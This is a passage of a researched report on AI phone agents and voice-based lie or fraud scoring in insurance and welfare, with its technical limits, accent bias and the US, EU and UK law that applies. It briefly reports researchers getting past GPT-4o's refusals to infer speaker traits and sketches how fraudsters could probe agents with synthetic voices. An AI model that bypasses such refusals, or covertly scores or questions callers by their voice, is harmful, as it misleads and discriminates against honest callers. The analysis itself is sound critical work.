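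Clearspeed is now making a similar pitch to American welfare agencies. Its *Real-Time Risk Screening for SNAP Program Integrity* offers state agencies automated yes-or-no questions for applicants to SNAP, the federal programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. The company says agencies can find risks before they pay, without delaying legitimate applicants. Hutton made much the same promise in 2007, that honest people would be served quickly.

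In May 2026 the company publicised an article, *Modernizing Federal Benefit Integrity Before the Money Goes Out the Door* (Lemoine, 2026), calling for checks of this kind before federal agencies pay out any money. It cites the $186 billion of improper payments that the government reported for the 2025 financial year, a category that includes officials' mistakes and payments with missing paperwork as well as fraud.

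Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman and former special forces officer, told Fox Business that he had met Clearspeed and was exploring how its technology could protect soldiers and reduce fraud. No American welfare agency appears to have announced using the product on applicants, but states are adopting other kinds of AI. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and a planned system in Florida to check eligibility for SNAP. These tools can make serious mistakes, but an official can check an eligibility decision against the applicant's documents and the rules.

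A state that wanted to try voice scoring could copy the most useful part of the British trials by investigating a random sample of the people the system clears. It should also check every high-risk case, including those that look obviously genuine, and record honest mistakes separately from lies.

Mistakes are probably common in SNAP because its rules are not intuitive. A household generally means people who live together and buy and prepare food together. Someone who lives and cooks with her brother but pays her own rent might sincerely say that she is a household of one. A caseworker could find the mistake by asking who she eats with.

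## AI phone agents that score callers without telling them

In the British welfare trials, an officer rang the claimant, read out the script and decided what a beep meant, all of which a voice agent can do. Insurers have started using agents to take claims. Perspective AI's *AI for Insurance Claims Processing* cites Aspire General Insurance, where the supplier Liberate Innovations announced one in March 2026. Shankaran, who founded the voice-agent company CallSphere, says a claims call costs about $25 with a human operator and $2 with an agent. That is a seller's estimate, but the saving would be large even if the figures were somewhat wrong.

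### Two ways to build an agent

*MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside voice agents, describes the usual design as a chain of components. One detects when the caller has stopped speaking. A speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, and a language model reads the text and chooses a reply or an action, such as looking up the caller's policy. A synthesiser then speaks the reply. The transcript does not preserve the caller's tone of voice, as *VoiceLongMemEval* (2026) points out.

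The alternative to a chain is a single model that takes in sound and produces sound. An early example was GPT-4o, which used one neural network for all its input and output and replied in about a third of a second on average, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Newer examples are Google's Gemini Live and GPT-Realtime-2, described in OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which compares such products, notes that the parts of a chain are often easier to control or replace, while a single model can answer faster and keep sounds that a transcript would lose.

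A judgement of the caller's voice can enter either design in several places.

| Where it enters | In a chain | In a single model | What remains after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate emotion or stress module | Analyses the audio alongside the recogniser | Can run alongside the model | A number, if the company keeps it |
| A prompt asking for a fraud rating | Reflects only the words, unless a module adds something about the voice | Can reflect the voice as well as the words | A rating, perhaps with a written reason |
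| A field in the customer's record | Stores the output of a module or prompt | The same | A note that later staff and agents can read |
| The agent's own tone and questions | Change with the voice only if a module reports on it | Can change without anyone asking for a judgement | Only the recording |

The last of these would be the hardest to discover. Suppose a caller with an unsteady voice reports a stolen necklace, and the agent asks her for a receipt it would not have requested from a calmer caller. No one asked the agent to assess her honesty, and it produced no score. The insurer would notice the pattern only by comparing many calls.

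### What companies offer

*A developer's guide to Gemini Live API in Vertex AI* (Saboo and Akil, 2025), written by two Google employees, describes a feature called affective dialogue. The model interprets the caller's tone, emotion and pace, and the agent adjusts its own tone to calm an angry caller or sympathise with an upset one. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* also advertises that the model responds appropriately to users' emotional expressions. To do this, the model needs to judge only how the caller sounds.

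However, the demonstration agent in the guide can also issue refunds and transfer callers to a person. It combines what the customer shows the camera with "emotional understanding to drive real actions". Saboo and Akil do not suggest that an agent should refuse a refund because the customer sounds tense. But the same model interprets the tone and controls the refund, so a developer who wants to separate them has to build in that separation.

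Companies that sell agents for insurance claims often mention fraud, but usually not in connection with tone. Strada lists detecting emotions among the abilities of voice agents and flagging fraud among their tasks, but does not say that the agents use emotions to flag fraud. Shankaran says that voice biometrics, location, the caller's device and the pattern of answers produce scores for a human adjuster. Voice biometrics normally means checking who is speaking, so this is probably not voice scoring. According to Perspective AI, the agents of another supplier, Five Sigma, ask further questions when an answer is vague. SAS's *Agentic AI raises the stakes in the insurance fraud battle* (2026) describes agents that score claims from documents, images and links between the people involved.

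Modulate sells insurers a system called Velma, which analyses the recording and transcript of a live call and reports signs of risk to staff. Modulate's *AI Fraud Detection for Insurance* (2026) says that voice-based detection uses stress, pitch and pacing "to identify lies". The signs it lists include hesitation, over-explaining and a calm tone when describing something stressful. A burglary victim could therefore seem suspicious whether they sounded stressed or calm. Modulate gives no accuracy figures for these signs and does not say whether callers know about the analysis. It says that people should still make the final judgement in serious cases.

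Insurers already use AI phone agents for claims, and some products score callers' voices for signs of lying. No public report or document appears to show an insurer or benefit office secretly combining the two. The closest known case is Clearspeed's automated questionnaire, though the company's chief executive says that people are asked for consent. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because callers cannot complain about a score they do not know exists. Most of the British claimants whom Adams and colleagues interviewed had not realised that software was analysing their voices, even though an officer had read them a notice.

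### What developers allow

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it distinguished two kinds of inference from a voice. "Ungrounded inference" means drawing conclusions that the audio alone could not support, such as a speaker's intelligence, personality or criminal history. OpenAI trained the model to refuse these requests. "Sensitive trait attribution" covers traits that someone might plausibly hear, such as an accent, and the model was supposed to hedge its answers about these. Judging whether a caller is lying seems to belong in the first group, since nobody has shown how to do it from sound alone, but the list in the system card does not mention lying.

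The training raised the share of correct responses to such requests from 60% to 84%, so the released model still mishandled about one in six. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers later got round the model's refusals with simple changes to the prompt and obtained guesses about speakers' identity, gender and emotional state. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says testers tried to make the company's newer voice models identify speakers and sensitive traits. It gives no scores for these tests, though it does for other subjects, such as self-harm and personal data.

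OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contains the current rules for customers. Several of the rules are relevant to detecting lies from a voice, though none mentions it.

- Customers may not evaluate or classify people by their personal traits or biometric data. This would probably rule out a fraud score based on the voice, if OpenAI counts measurements of a voice as biometric data even when they do not identify the speaker.
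- Customers may not predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from personal traits or profiling. An insurer could reply that its score also uses the caller's answers.
- Customers may not infer emotions in workplaces or schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This protects an employee in a call centre but not the person ringing it.
- A person must review high-stakes decisions in insurance and essential government services. The British councils met this standard, and an insurer that sent flagged callers to an investigator would meet it too.

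OpenAI can also grant exceptions to particular partners. Anthropic has a similar rule on review, according to a machine-written summary on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Its policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations on matters such as insurance and public benefits, and requires that the people affected be told that AI was involved. A caller could be told that AI was involved without learning that it had assessed her voice.

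These rules apply only to the developers' own customers. An insurer could instead run an open model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, asked audio models to infer five sensitive attributes from voice recordings. GPT-4o's audio model refused 44.7% of the time, while two open models, Qwen3-Omni and MiMo-Audio, refused less than 0.3% of the time.

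### Do audio models listen to tone?

Even when a model rates a caller's voice, it may base the rating on her words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested five audio models on recordings of actors saying neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in different emotional tones. The models identified the emotion 16.5% to 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. On sighs, laughter and other sounds without words, they scored 15.7% to 22.7%, while always naming the most common emotion would have scored 32.6%.

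Adding a transcript raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the neutral sentences from 34.9% to 41.7%. But it lowered the score of an open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, from 34.0% to 19.8%, presumably because the neutral words led it to choose "neutral". *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) found that when words and voice conflicted, six audio models followed the words in 78% of cases.

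Information about the voice often gets into these models without affecting their answers. Even in the model that relied most on words, of those Banerjee and colleagues examined, a simple classifier could recover the speaker's identity from the data reaching the language model. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports that all the models tested encoded tone strongly at first, but that the final judgement of tone depended mostly on the words in some models and reflected the sound in others.

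Whether a model uses a speaker's voice also depends on what it is asked. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni whether a speaker was a child or an adult, it was right 90% of the time. When the same child's voice asked how to do something dangerous, such as use a power drill, the model took the speaker's age into account only 0.5% of the time. An agent is therefore more likely to use a caller's voice if a developer asks it directly how stressed the caller sounds than if it is left to hold an ordinary conversation. Its judgment may still be poor, since the best model identified emotions correctly only 64.3% of the time, compared with 91.2% for people, on a test that used deliberately obvious cues.

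For now, a fraud rating from a single-model agent may mostly reflect the caller's words, and an insurer that calls it voice analysis would be misdescribing it. This could change quickly. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) suggests training methods to make models use more of the sound, and there are good reasons to adopt them, since an assistant ought to notice when it is talking to a child. But the same training could make a claims agent more responsive to fear in a claimant's voice, and it would not teach the agent to tell whether the fear came from lying.

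### Accent and other traits

Audio models recognise some facts about a speaker better than feelings. In *MedVoiceBias* (2025), most of the six models tested identified gender correctly at least 96% of the time. The stronger models in Wang and colleagues' tests distinguished native from non-native accents 80.5% to 90% of the time. These traits don't indicate whether a caller is honest, but they could still affect a model's decisions.

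Wang and colleagues gave models pairs of speakers who read the same script in different voices and asked the models to choose between them. One set of questions concerned criminality. When a written version stated the difference between two people, Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral 97.3% of the time in English. When only the voices differed, it stayed neutral 27.9% of the time, and most of the other models hardly ever did. The choices of a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, leaned towards the stereotype in all five comparisons, including the criminality comparison between majority and minority accents.

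The question format exaggerates the problem because it pressed the models to choose. Adding a neutral option raised the share of neutral answers to the voice questions from 2.8% to 14.3%. A claims agent also hears only one caller at a time. Still, a model that associates an accent with crime is a poor choice for estimating fraud, even if nobody asks it to consider accents.

Tests of factual answers are more reassuring. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), one model's accuracy on English multiple-choice questions ranged only from 78.75% to 80.5% across American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options made a bigger difference. OpenAI found in 2024 that GPT-4o did only slightly worse with a varied set of voices than with its standard ones.

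Accent seems to matter more when the answer depends on judgement. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), judges compared the advice models gave to speakers with different accents. Advice to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of comparisons on helpfulness, the lowest share of any accent. On respectfulness, 88% of comparisons were ties. A caller who got worse help would have little reason to suspect it, because the agent would be just as polite to her. *VIBE* (2026), which used real recordings of second-language speakers, found that the effect of accent varied a good deal with the task.

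### What the older record implies

Voice scoring has the same main weaknesses whether a person or an AI agent conducts the call. Lying changes the voice only slightly, most callers are honest, and software that looks for hesitation will score people who stammer or speak a second language as unusual. But an AI agent changes four other things.

AI phone agents make it practical to score every call, whereas esure scored at most a tenth of its claims. If callers lied in 1% of a million calls a year, an agent with the error rates measured at the Oklahoma jail would raise about 84,000 false alarms. Each flag would also be less reliable, because callers with routine queries are less likely to be lying.

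When an AI agent takes the call, there may be nobody to question a high-risk flag. Council officers knew the flags could be wrong, and they left many high-risk claims unchecked because the claimant was obviously genuine. An AI agent that acted on every flag would have investigated all of those claims.

Third, a language model can give a reason for its score. A beep left the officer wondering what had caused it, but an agent could write in the file that the caller "hesitated over the value of the necklace and sounded anxious". An investigator would probably find this note harder to dismiss than a beep. The note may also be wrong about where the score came from, since a model that relies mainly on words could have inferred the anxiety from the word "burglary" rather than from the caller's voice. Nobody appears to have tested how such notes affect claims staff.

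Finally, a caller's score can carry over to later calls. *VoiceLongMemEval* tests whether assistants can remember in later conversations how a user sounded. That would be welcome in a companion, but a note in a customer's record that they "sounded evasive" could affect every later claim. False alarms would build up over a customer's calls, as they do over the answers in one call, and mostly for people whose voices tend to trigger them.

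A record of past calls could also help the caller, because it provides a better baseline than her voice as she gives her name and address. But most earlier calls will have been about bills or renewals, so if she sounds different when she reports a burglary, the burglary itself is the most likely reason.

Doing all this secretly would also give up the deterrent effect, which was probably the most useful thing about the older systems.

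### The case for agents

An agent could still treat callers better than the councils' officers did, without analysing their tone of voice. It can ask every caller the same questions at any hour. It can also check facts during the call, for instance by comparing the date of a theft with the start date of the policy, and give the caller a chance to explain any discrepancy immediately.

Insurers could also test agents more easily, cheaply and often than human staff. The simulated callers in *MTVA-Bench* follow a brief that fixes who they are and what they know, so a tester knows what is true. An insurer could have such callers tell the same honest story in a fluent voice and in a stammering one, much as Wang and colleagues did with accents. If the agent flagged 8.5% of the fluent calls and 20% of the stammering ones, about 145 calls of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.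 At Shankaran's price, the test would cost less than $600.

A test with simulated callers can measure false alarms and unequal treatment, but it cannot show whether the agent detects lies. A simulated caller told to lie has no fear of being caught, so the insurer would still need real claims whose truth it had established independently.

Checking facts can go wrong too. *MTVA-Bench* begins with a caller whose tracking number is useless because the speech recogniser gets one digit wrong. In a claims call, the same mistake in a date would look like a contradiction. Recognisers make more mistakes with second-language speakers, so even an agent that reads only transcripts could flag these callers more often. The detector that decides when a caller has finished speaking sometimes splits one sentence into two or three messages, probably more often for callers who pause a lot.

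The scoring instructions for *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of complete voice agents, treat a missing digit or changed character in a transcript of the agent's speech as a probable transcription error, unless later events show that the agent had the wrong information. An insurer should give its callers the same benefit of the doubt and have the agent read important details back to them.

### Callers with synthetic voices

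Voice scoring assumes that lying affects the speaker's body. Synthetic speech is produced without breath or a larynx, and software sets its pitch and pauses, so any score an insurer calculates from it reflects that software.

This gives dishonest callers an easy way round the system. Modulate warns that fraudsters are starting to use AI agents, and cites the security company Pindrop's finding that synthetic voice attacks on insurers rose by 475% in 2024. The percentage alone doesn't show how many attacks there were, and both companies sell protection against such attacks. But a fraudster would need only a voice that the software rates as calm, and could find one by making harmless enquiries in several voices and noting which didn't lead to extra questions. If 100 of 500 false claims came from voices that never set off a flag, software with the jail's sensitivity would flag 60 false claims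 instead of 75, and just as many honest callers as before.

Some honest callers will also use synthetic voices. A person who cannot speak may type her answers for a computer to read aloud, and a busy policyholder may have an AI agent report a broken windscreen. Software that treats a flat or unusual voice as suspicious could flag both. Detecting synthetic speech may help an insurer confirm who is calling, but the sensible response to a synthetic voice is to discard the voice score and check the claim as usual.

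McConvey reports that AI callers can also distort fraud statistics. An insurer that counts abandoned claims as prevented fraud would include every automated caller that hung up halfway through.

When a policyholder's AI agent reports a claim to an insurer's AI agent, it may be unclear what would count as a lie. The policyholder's agent could give the wrong date for a theft because it misread an email. The policyholder would not have lied and might not know about the error. The insurer's agent could find it by comparing the date with the police report.

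## What the law says about scoring a caller's voice

Suppose a woman calls her insurer to report a theft. A voice agent rates her honesty from the sound of her answers and refers her claim to an investigator without telling her. Neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act bans this outright. In California and Pennsylvania the insurer would probably need her consent, and since August 2026 an insurer in the EU has probably had to tell her. Much depends on whether a court or regulator thinks the software assesses lies, emotions or, as some sellers maintain, only risk.

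### May an insurer score her voice at all?

The strictest American law protects workers. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from asking staff or job applicants to take a lie detector test, according to the official notice in Samuel Merritt University's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act*. Section 2001 of the U.S. Code's title on labor defines lie detectors to include voice stress analyzers as well as polygraphs. The Code of Federal Regulations also includes any system that uses voice stress analysis, even one that gives no opinion on honesty, so an employer can't avoid the law by buying a product that reports only stress. The Labor Department can fine an employer up to roughly $26,000 for a violation.

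The woman with the necklace is a customer, so the Act does not protect her. It might protect someone claiming for an injury at work. The Act's definition of an employer includes anyone acting "directly or indirectly in the interest of an employer" towards an employee, and an insurer that handles injury claims for an employer could arguably fit. The insurer would reply that it acts in its own interest. The question has some practical importance because sellers have offered voice scoring for workers' compensation since at least 2003.

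The EU makes a similar distinction between employees and customers. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The fine is up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not stop it tracking its customers' anger or impatience. The Commission also reads the safety exception narrowly, so protecting property against fraud does not count.

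The law therefore protects the operator from this kind of analysis but not the caller. The Act's ban covers work and education because of the imbalance of power there, but a tenant waiting for a council to pay her rent is hardly in a stronger position than an employee. If an insurer's voice agent hands the call to a person and the software keeps analysing both voices, the insurer may also be breaking the ban by analysing the operator's voice.

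Another ban, in Article 5(1)(d), could affect welfare offices. It forbids assessing or predicting the risk that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Benefit fraud can be a crime, so an office that cut off payments on a voice score alone would come close to breaching the ban. But the Commission excludes administrative offences, and a score for a statement the caller has just made may not count as a prediction. An office whose staff also checked objective facts would have a strong defence.

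Public bodies can also choose to stop using the technology. California's prison department banned the CVSA in August 2024, according to Prison Legal News' *California Prisons Ban High-Tech Lie Detector* (2024), but the ban does not apply to insurers.

### Must she know or agree?

California has the most direct rule. Section 637.3 of its Penal Code forbids examining "voice prints or other voice stress patterns" to judge whether a person's statements are true, unless that person agreed in writing beforehand. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. An insurer that secretly scored 10,000 Californians once each could lose $10 million in a class action.

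The legislature passed the rule in 1978, when the Psychological Stress Evaluator was on sale. In *Balanzar v. Fidelity Brokerage Services* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California reviewed the records from that year. Experts had told legislators that people are often under stress for reasons other than lying, and that the machines would register that stress as a lie. The court concluded that the legislature was concerned about secret and inaccurate lie detection, not about the privacy of people's voices in general.

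The customer's claim failed under that reading. Fidelity was using voiceprints to check who was calling, and the court held that this was a biometric passcode, not a lie detector. The same reading would help the woman with the necklace, because the agent is judging whether her story is true.

The case also shows where an insurer would fight such a claim:

- *Consent.* Fidelity argued that the customer had agreed by accepting its account terms. She replied that the terms merely advertised the system. The court left the question for later, so it is unclear whether a sentence in a policy document would be enough. An announcement at the start of a call is much weaker, since the caller has signed nothing.
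- *Place.* The law applies to a person or entity "in this state", and Fidelity said that its servers and staff for the system were elsewhere. The court allowed an inference that calls to Fidelity's 34 Californian offices involved use of the system there. An insurer with no office in California might have a better argument.
- *Time.* A caller has one year to sue. The court treated each examination of a voice as a possible new violation, and left open whether the clock could start later for customers who had no way of knowing.

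The section exempts peace officers on duty. California gives some county welfare fraud investigators that status, so a welfare agency might try to claim the exemption, although a voice agent is not an officer.

Banks and an insurer have faced similar suits. *Class Actions Claim Banks Analyze California Callers' Voices Without Consent* describes the argument that spoken agreement on the telephone is not written consent. *Insurer Seeks To Toss Privacy Suit Over Voice Recordings* (Liberatore, 2023) reports that a unit of Progressive asked a court to dismiss a suit over technology for identifying customers. These cases concerned the caller's identity, so they offer little guidance on scoring a caller's honesty.

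The closest case to fraud scoring is *Turner v. Nuance Communications*. Customers of Chase bank sued its supplier Nuance over Gatekeeper, which Nuance marketed as an "AI Risk Engine" that made "fraud risk assessments". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the lie-detection claim in May 2024, with permission to amend it. The judge found nothing in the complaint to suggest that Gatekeeper tested the truth of any specific statement, since it compared callers' voices with stored ones. A product that rates a caller's "no" to a particular question about their claim would be much harder to defend on that ground, even if the seller calls it a risk rating.

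Pennsylvania made secret voice lie detection a crime in the same year as California's law. Its statute, *Breach of privacy by using a psychological-stress evaluator*, in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes, bars the use of devices that measure "voice waves or tonal inflections" to judge a person's truthfulness without that person's consent, which need not be in writing. The offence is a second-degree misdemeanour, which carries up to two years in prison. The wording would cover most voice scoring meant to judge truth, including methods not based on microtremor.

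### The wiretapping suits

Most US lawsuits over AI phone systems rely on older eavesdropping laws, which do not require plaintiffs to prove that anyone was detecting lies. Section 631 of California's Penal Code covers intercepting a call, and section 632 covers recording or eavesdropping on a confidential call without everyone's consent. Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) says plaintiffs can recover $5,000 or more per violation without proving a loss.

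Judges have let several of these suits go ahead. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) describes one by a woman who rang Domino's to order a pizza and reached an AI assistant made by ConverseNow. In February 2025 a judge let a suit over Google's contact-centre software, which includes a virtual agent, proceed (ZwillGen, *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed*). The case nearest to voice scoring is *Valencia v. Invoca*, in which a judge ruled in November 2025 that undisclosed AI analysis of calls by an outside supplier, including sentiment detection, was enough to allege eavesdropping. Farley and Saladrigas's *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (2026) discusses the ruling and suggests that the usual notice that a call may be recorded might not be enough.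 The British councils' notice, which mentioned analysis but not the voice, would probably have drawn the same objection.

These rulings only allowed the cases to continue; none decided that a company had broken the law. The suits also have three weaknesses as a protection against voice scoring.

Section 631 applies only to outsiders, because a person cannot wiretap their own conversation. A supplier that can use the recordings for its own purposes may count as an outsider. An insurer that runs an open model on its own computers is a party to the call. It still needs consent to record a confidential conversation.

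Section 631 also protects the contents of a call more clearly than the sound of it. Nuance argued that its system analysed only characteristics of the speaker, but it lost on that point because the plaintiffs alleged that the system also examined callers' word choice and grammar. A company whose software scores only the sound of a voice would have a stronger argument.

Defendants sometimes win. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a suit against the telephone platform RingCentral, whose AI transcribed calls to dental clinics and analysed their sentiment. Farley and Saladrigas explain that federal law exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business, and the judge held that AI analysis was part of RingCentral's core service. The plaintiff made no claims under state law. In June 2026 a federal ruling for the pizza chain Papa John's, in a dispute about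 internet telephony, narrowed section 632.7, a Californian rule on recording mobile and cordless calls (Loeb & Loeb, *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave*, 2026). A month later a plaintiff relied on the same section to sue SoundHound, whose AI answers restaurants' phones (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, *The Wave Continues to Build*, 2026). That suit is in a state court, which does not have to follow the federal ruling.

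### The European duty to tell callers

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply voice agents must design them so that callers know they are talking to an AI, and organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. The fine for breaking either duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Whether the second duty covers an honesty score depends on the definition of emotion recognition. Article 3(39) defines it as identifying or inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which for this purpose includes the characteristics of a voice, even if nobody uses them to identify the speaker. An honesty score arguably infers an intention, since a liar means to deceive. The Commission supports this reading in its guidelines on prohibited practices, where it interprets "emotions or intentions" broadly and mentions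 lie detectors among the uses of emotion recognition.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a call-centre example. Software that uses customers' tone, pitch and volume to tell whether they are happy or angry counts as emotion recognition, whether its purpose is to compile statistics or to pass angry callers to a person. A company can't avoid this classification by calling the output an "attitude". The same should apply to a system that labels a caller "evasive", though the example does not deal with fraud.

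The duty in Article 50(3) does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, subject to safeguards. An insurer could claim that it is detecting fraud, but the exception requires that the law permit the system, and the absence of a law against voice scoring may not be enough. A welfare agency with statutory powers to investigate fraud is better placed to rely on the exception.

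A notice to callers under Article 50(3) also does not make the underlying use lawful, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. Data protection law has its own requirements, and regulators have enforced them against voice analysis. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then roughly €700,000, over software that analysed recorded customer calls, including the callers' emotions. The bank had told customers that it recorded calls for quality control and to prevent complaints, but had not properly explained the analysis.

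### Must the score work?

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which it lists in an annex. Whether a voice score counts as high-risk depends on who uses it and for what purpose.

| Use of the voice score | Relevant entry in Annex III | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A welfare office decides who qualifies for a benefit | 5(a), public benefits | Yes |
| An insurer assesses or prices a life or health policy | 5(c), life and health insurance | Yes |
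| An insurer looks for fraud in a motor or home claim | 1(c), emotion recognition | Only if the software infers emotions or intentions |
| The police question a suspect | 6(b), polygraphs and similar tools | Yes |
| An insurer's software checks only the transcript of a home claim | None | No |

The insurance entry therefore leaves out motor and home claims, where insurers have mostly used voice scoring. It may also leave out fraud checks on life insurance claims, because checking a claim is different from pricing a policy. The emotion recognition entry could still cover all of these uses. To avoid that entry, an insurer would have to argue that its software infers neither emotions nor intentions. The insurer might point out that the Act lists polygraphs separately, and only for police, migration and border authorities, which suggests that legislators did not think of lie detection as emotion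 recognition.

The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tools, but not those that profile people. Scoring an individual's honesty looks very much like profiling, so the exemption probably wouldn't cover an insurer's or welfare office's flag, even if the flag is only a preparatory step before a person decides. Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, also reads the exemption as covering tools that don't evaluate individuals.

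High-risk systems need risk management, good data, human oversight and registration. Suppliers must test a system's accuracy and state it in the instructions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. A supplier might measure accuracy against listeners' opinions of how callers sound rather than against whether the callers lied. An outside body must check emotion recognition systems unless the supplier has followed official technical standards. People seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the part the system played.

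These duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Arthur Cox, *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*). The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market by the deadline unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must eventually bring theirs into line. A motor insurer could therefore buy a voice scoring system before the deadline and use it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk duties. The guidelines on which systems are high-risk are still a draft, and Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that even the final version will not be binding.

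### Can she contest the result?

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a claim. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the caller can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. An insurer would struggle to show that it needs a voice score to fulfil a theft policy, since insurers paid theft claims for generations without one.

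In the case of the necklace, though, the score only sends her to an investigator. If the investigator makes a real enquiry and then decides, the decision is not fully automated. The EU's highest court made this defence harder to use in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to accept or refuse a customer. A claimant could argue the same about a supplier's voice score if the insurer's staff usually follow it, but she would first need to find out that the score exists.

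Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically on a wider range of legal grounds if they tell people, let them respond and offer human review. The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, such as health information. Under British and EU data protection law, a voice recording does not usually count as sensitive unless someone uses it to identify the speaker. The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, but its definition does not change this. A score that marked callers down for a stammer might reveal something about their health, but a court would have to decide whether it did.

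In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, warned organisations about emotion analysis in general. It said the technology was immature and could discriminate against people, and that it had not yet seen a version that complied with data protection law. The warning did not ban the technology, but an insurer that bought such a product afterwards could not easily claim to be unaware of these concerns.

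American insurance regulators look at the insurer's conduct and do not need to decide whether a product detects emotions. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI, and about half the states had issued it by 2025. It states that existing laws on unfair claims handling and discrimination apply to decisions insurers make with AI. It also calls for a written programme on AI covering the whole business, including claims and fraud detection, and regulators can ask to see how an insurer tested a system it bought. The bulletin is the nearest American equivalent to a requirement that voice scores work, but it sets no standard of accuracy, and customers cannot sue under it.

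Colorado has a firmer rule, a 2021 law that forbids insurers from using outside data, or algorithms based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, national origin, sex, disability and other characteristics. The law covers claims handling, and a voice score from a supplier might count as outside data. If the score flagged honest callers who stammer or have a foreign accent far more often than other honest callers, the insurer could have to defend its use. But the state's detailed rules cover life, health and private motor insurance, not home insurance, so they don't apply to the necklace claim.

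### What if the product measures only "risk"?

Clearspeed denies that its product detects lies, stress or emotion, and the effect of such a denial varies from one law to the next.

A seller would have to show that its product does not analyse stress at all to avoid the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which would be hard if its own staff describe a "fight or flight" signal. Under the Californian and Pennsylvanian laws, what matters is whether the user is trying to judge the truth of statements. Even if the product is said to measure "risk", a court could consider what the insurer does with the result, such as questioning a customer again about an answer that the system flagged. No court appears to have decided such a case.

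The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition leaves more room for argument. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and a seller might argue that arousal is one. It also excludes detecting obvious features such as a raised voice or a whisper, unless someone uses them to infer an emotion or intention. Software that only matched sounds to bad claims, and inferred nothing about the speaker, would probably fall outside the definition. But a fraud score is a judgement about dishonesty, and it is difficult to see how an insurer could act on one without inferring an intention to deceive.

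A risk score attached to a named claimant is personal data, so data protection law applies whatever the score is called or supposed to measure.

The hardest case for all these laws is a voice agent that has no scoring feature but questions nervous callers more closely. The insurer has bought no lie detector and stored no score. The high-risk list covers systems *intended* for emotion recognition, and the insurer could truthfully say it intended the agent only to handle calls. A discrimination claim would still be possible, because it can rest on how the agent treated different groups of callers.
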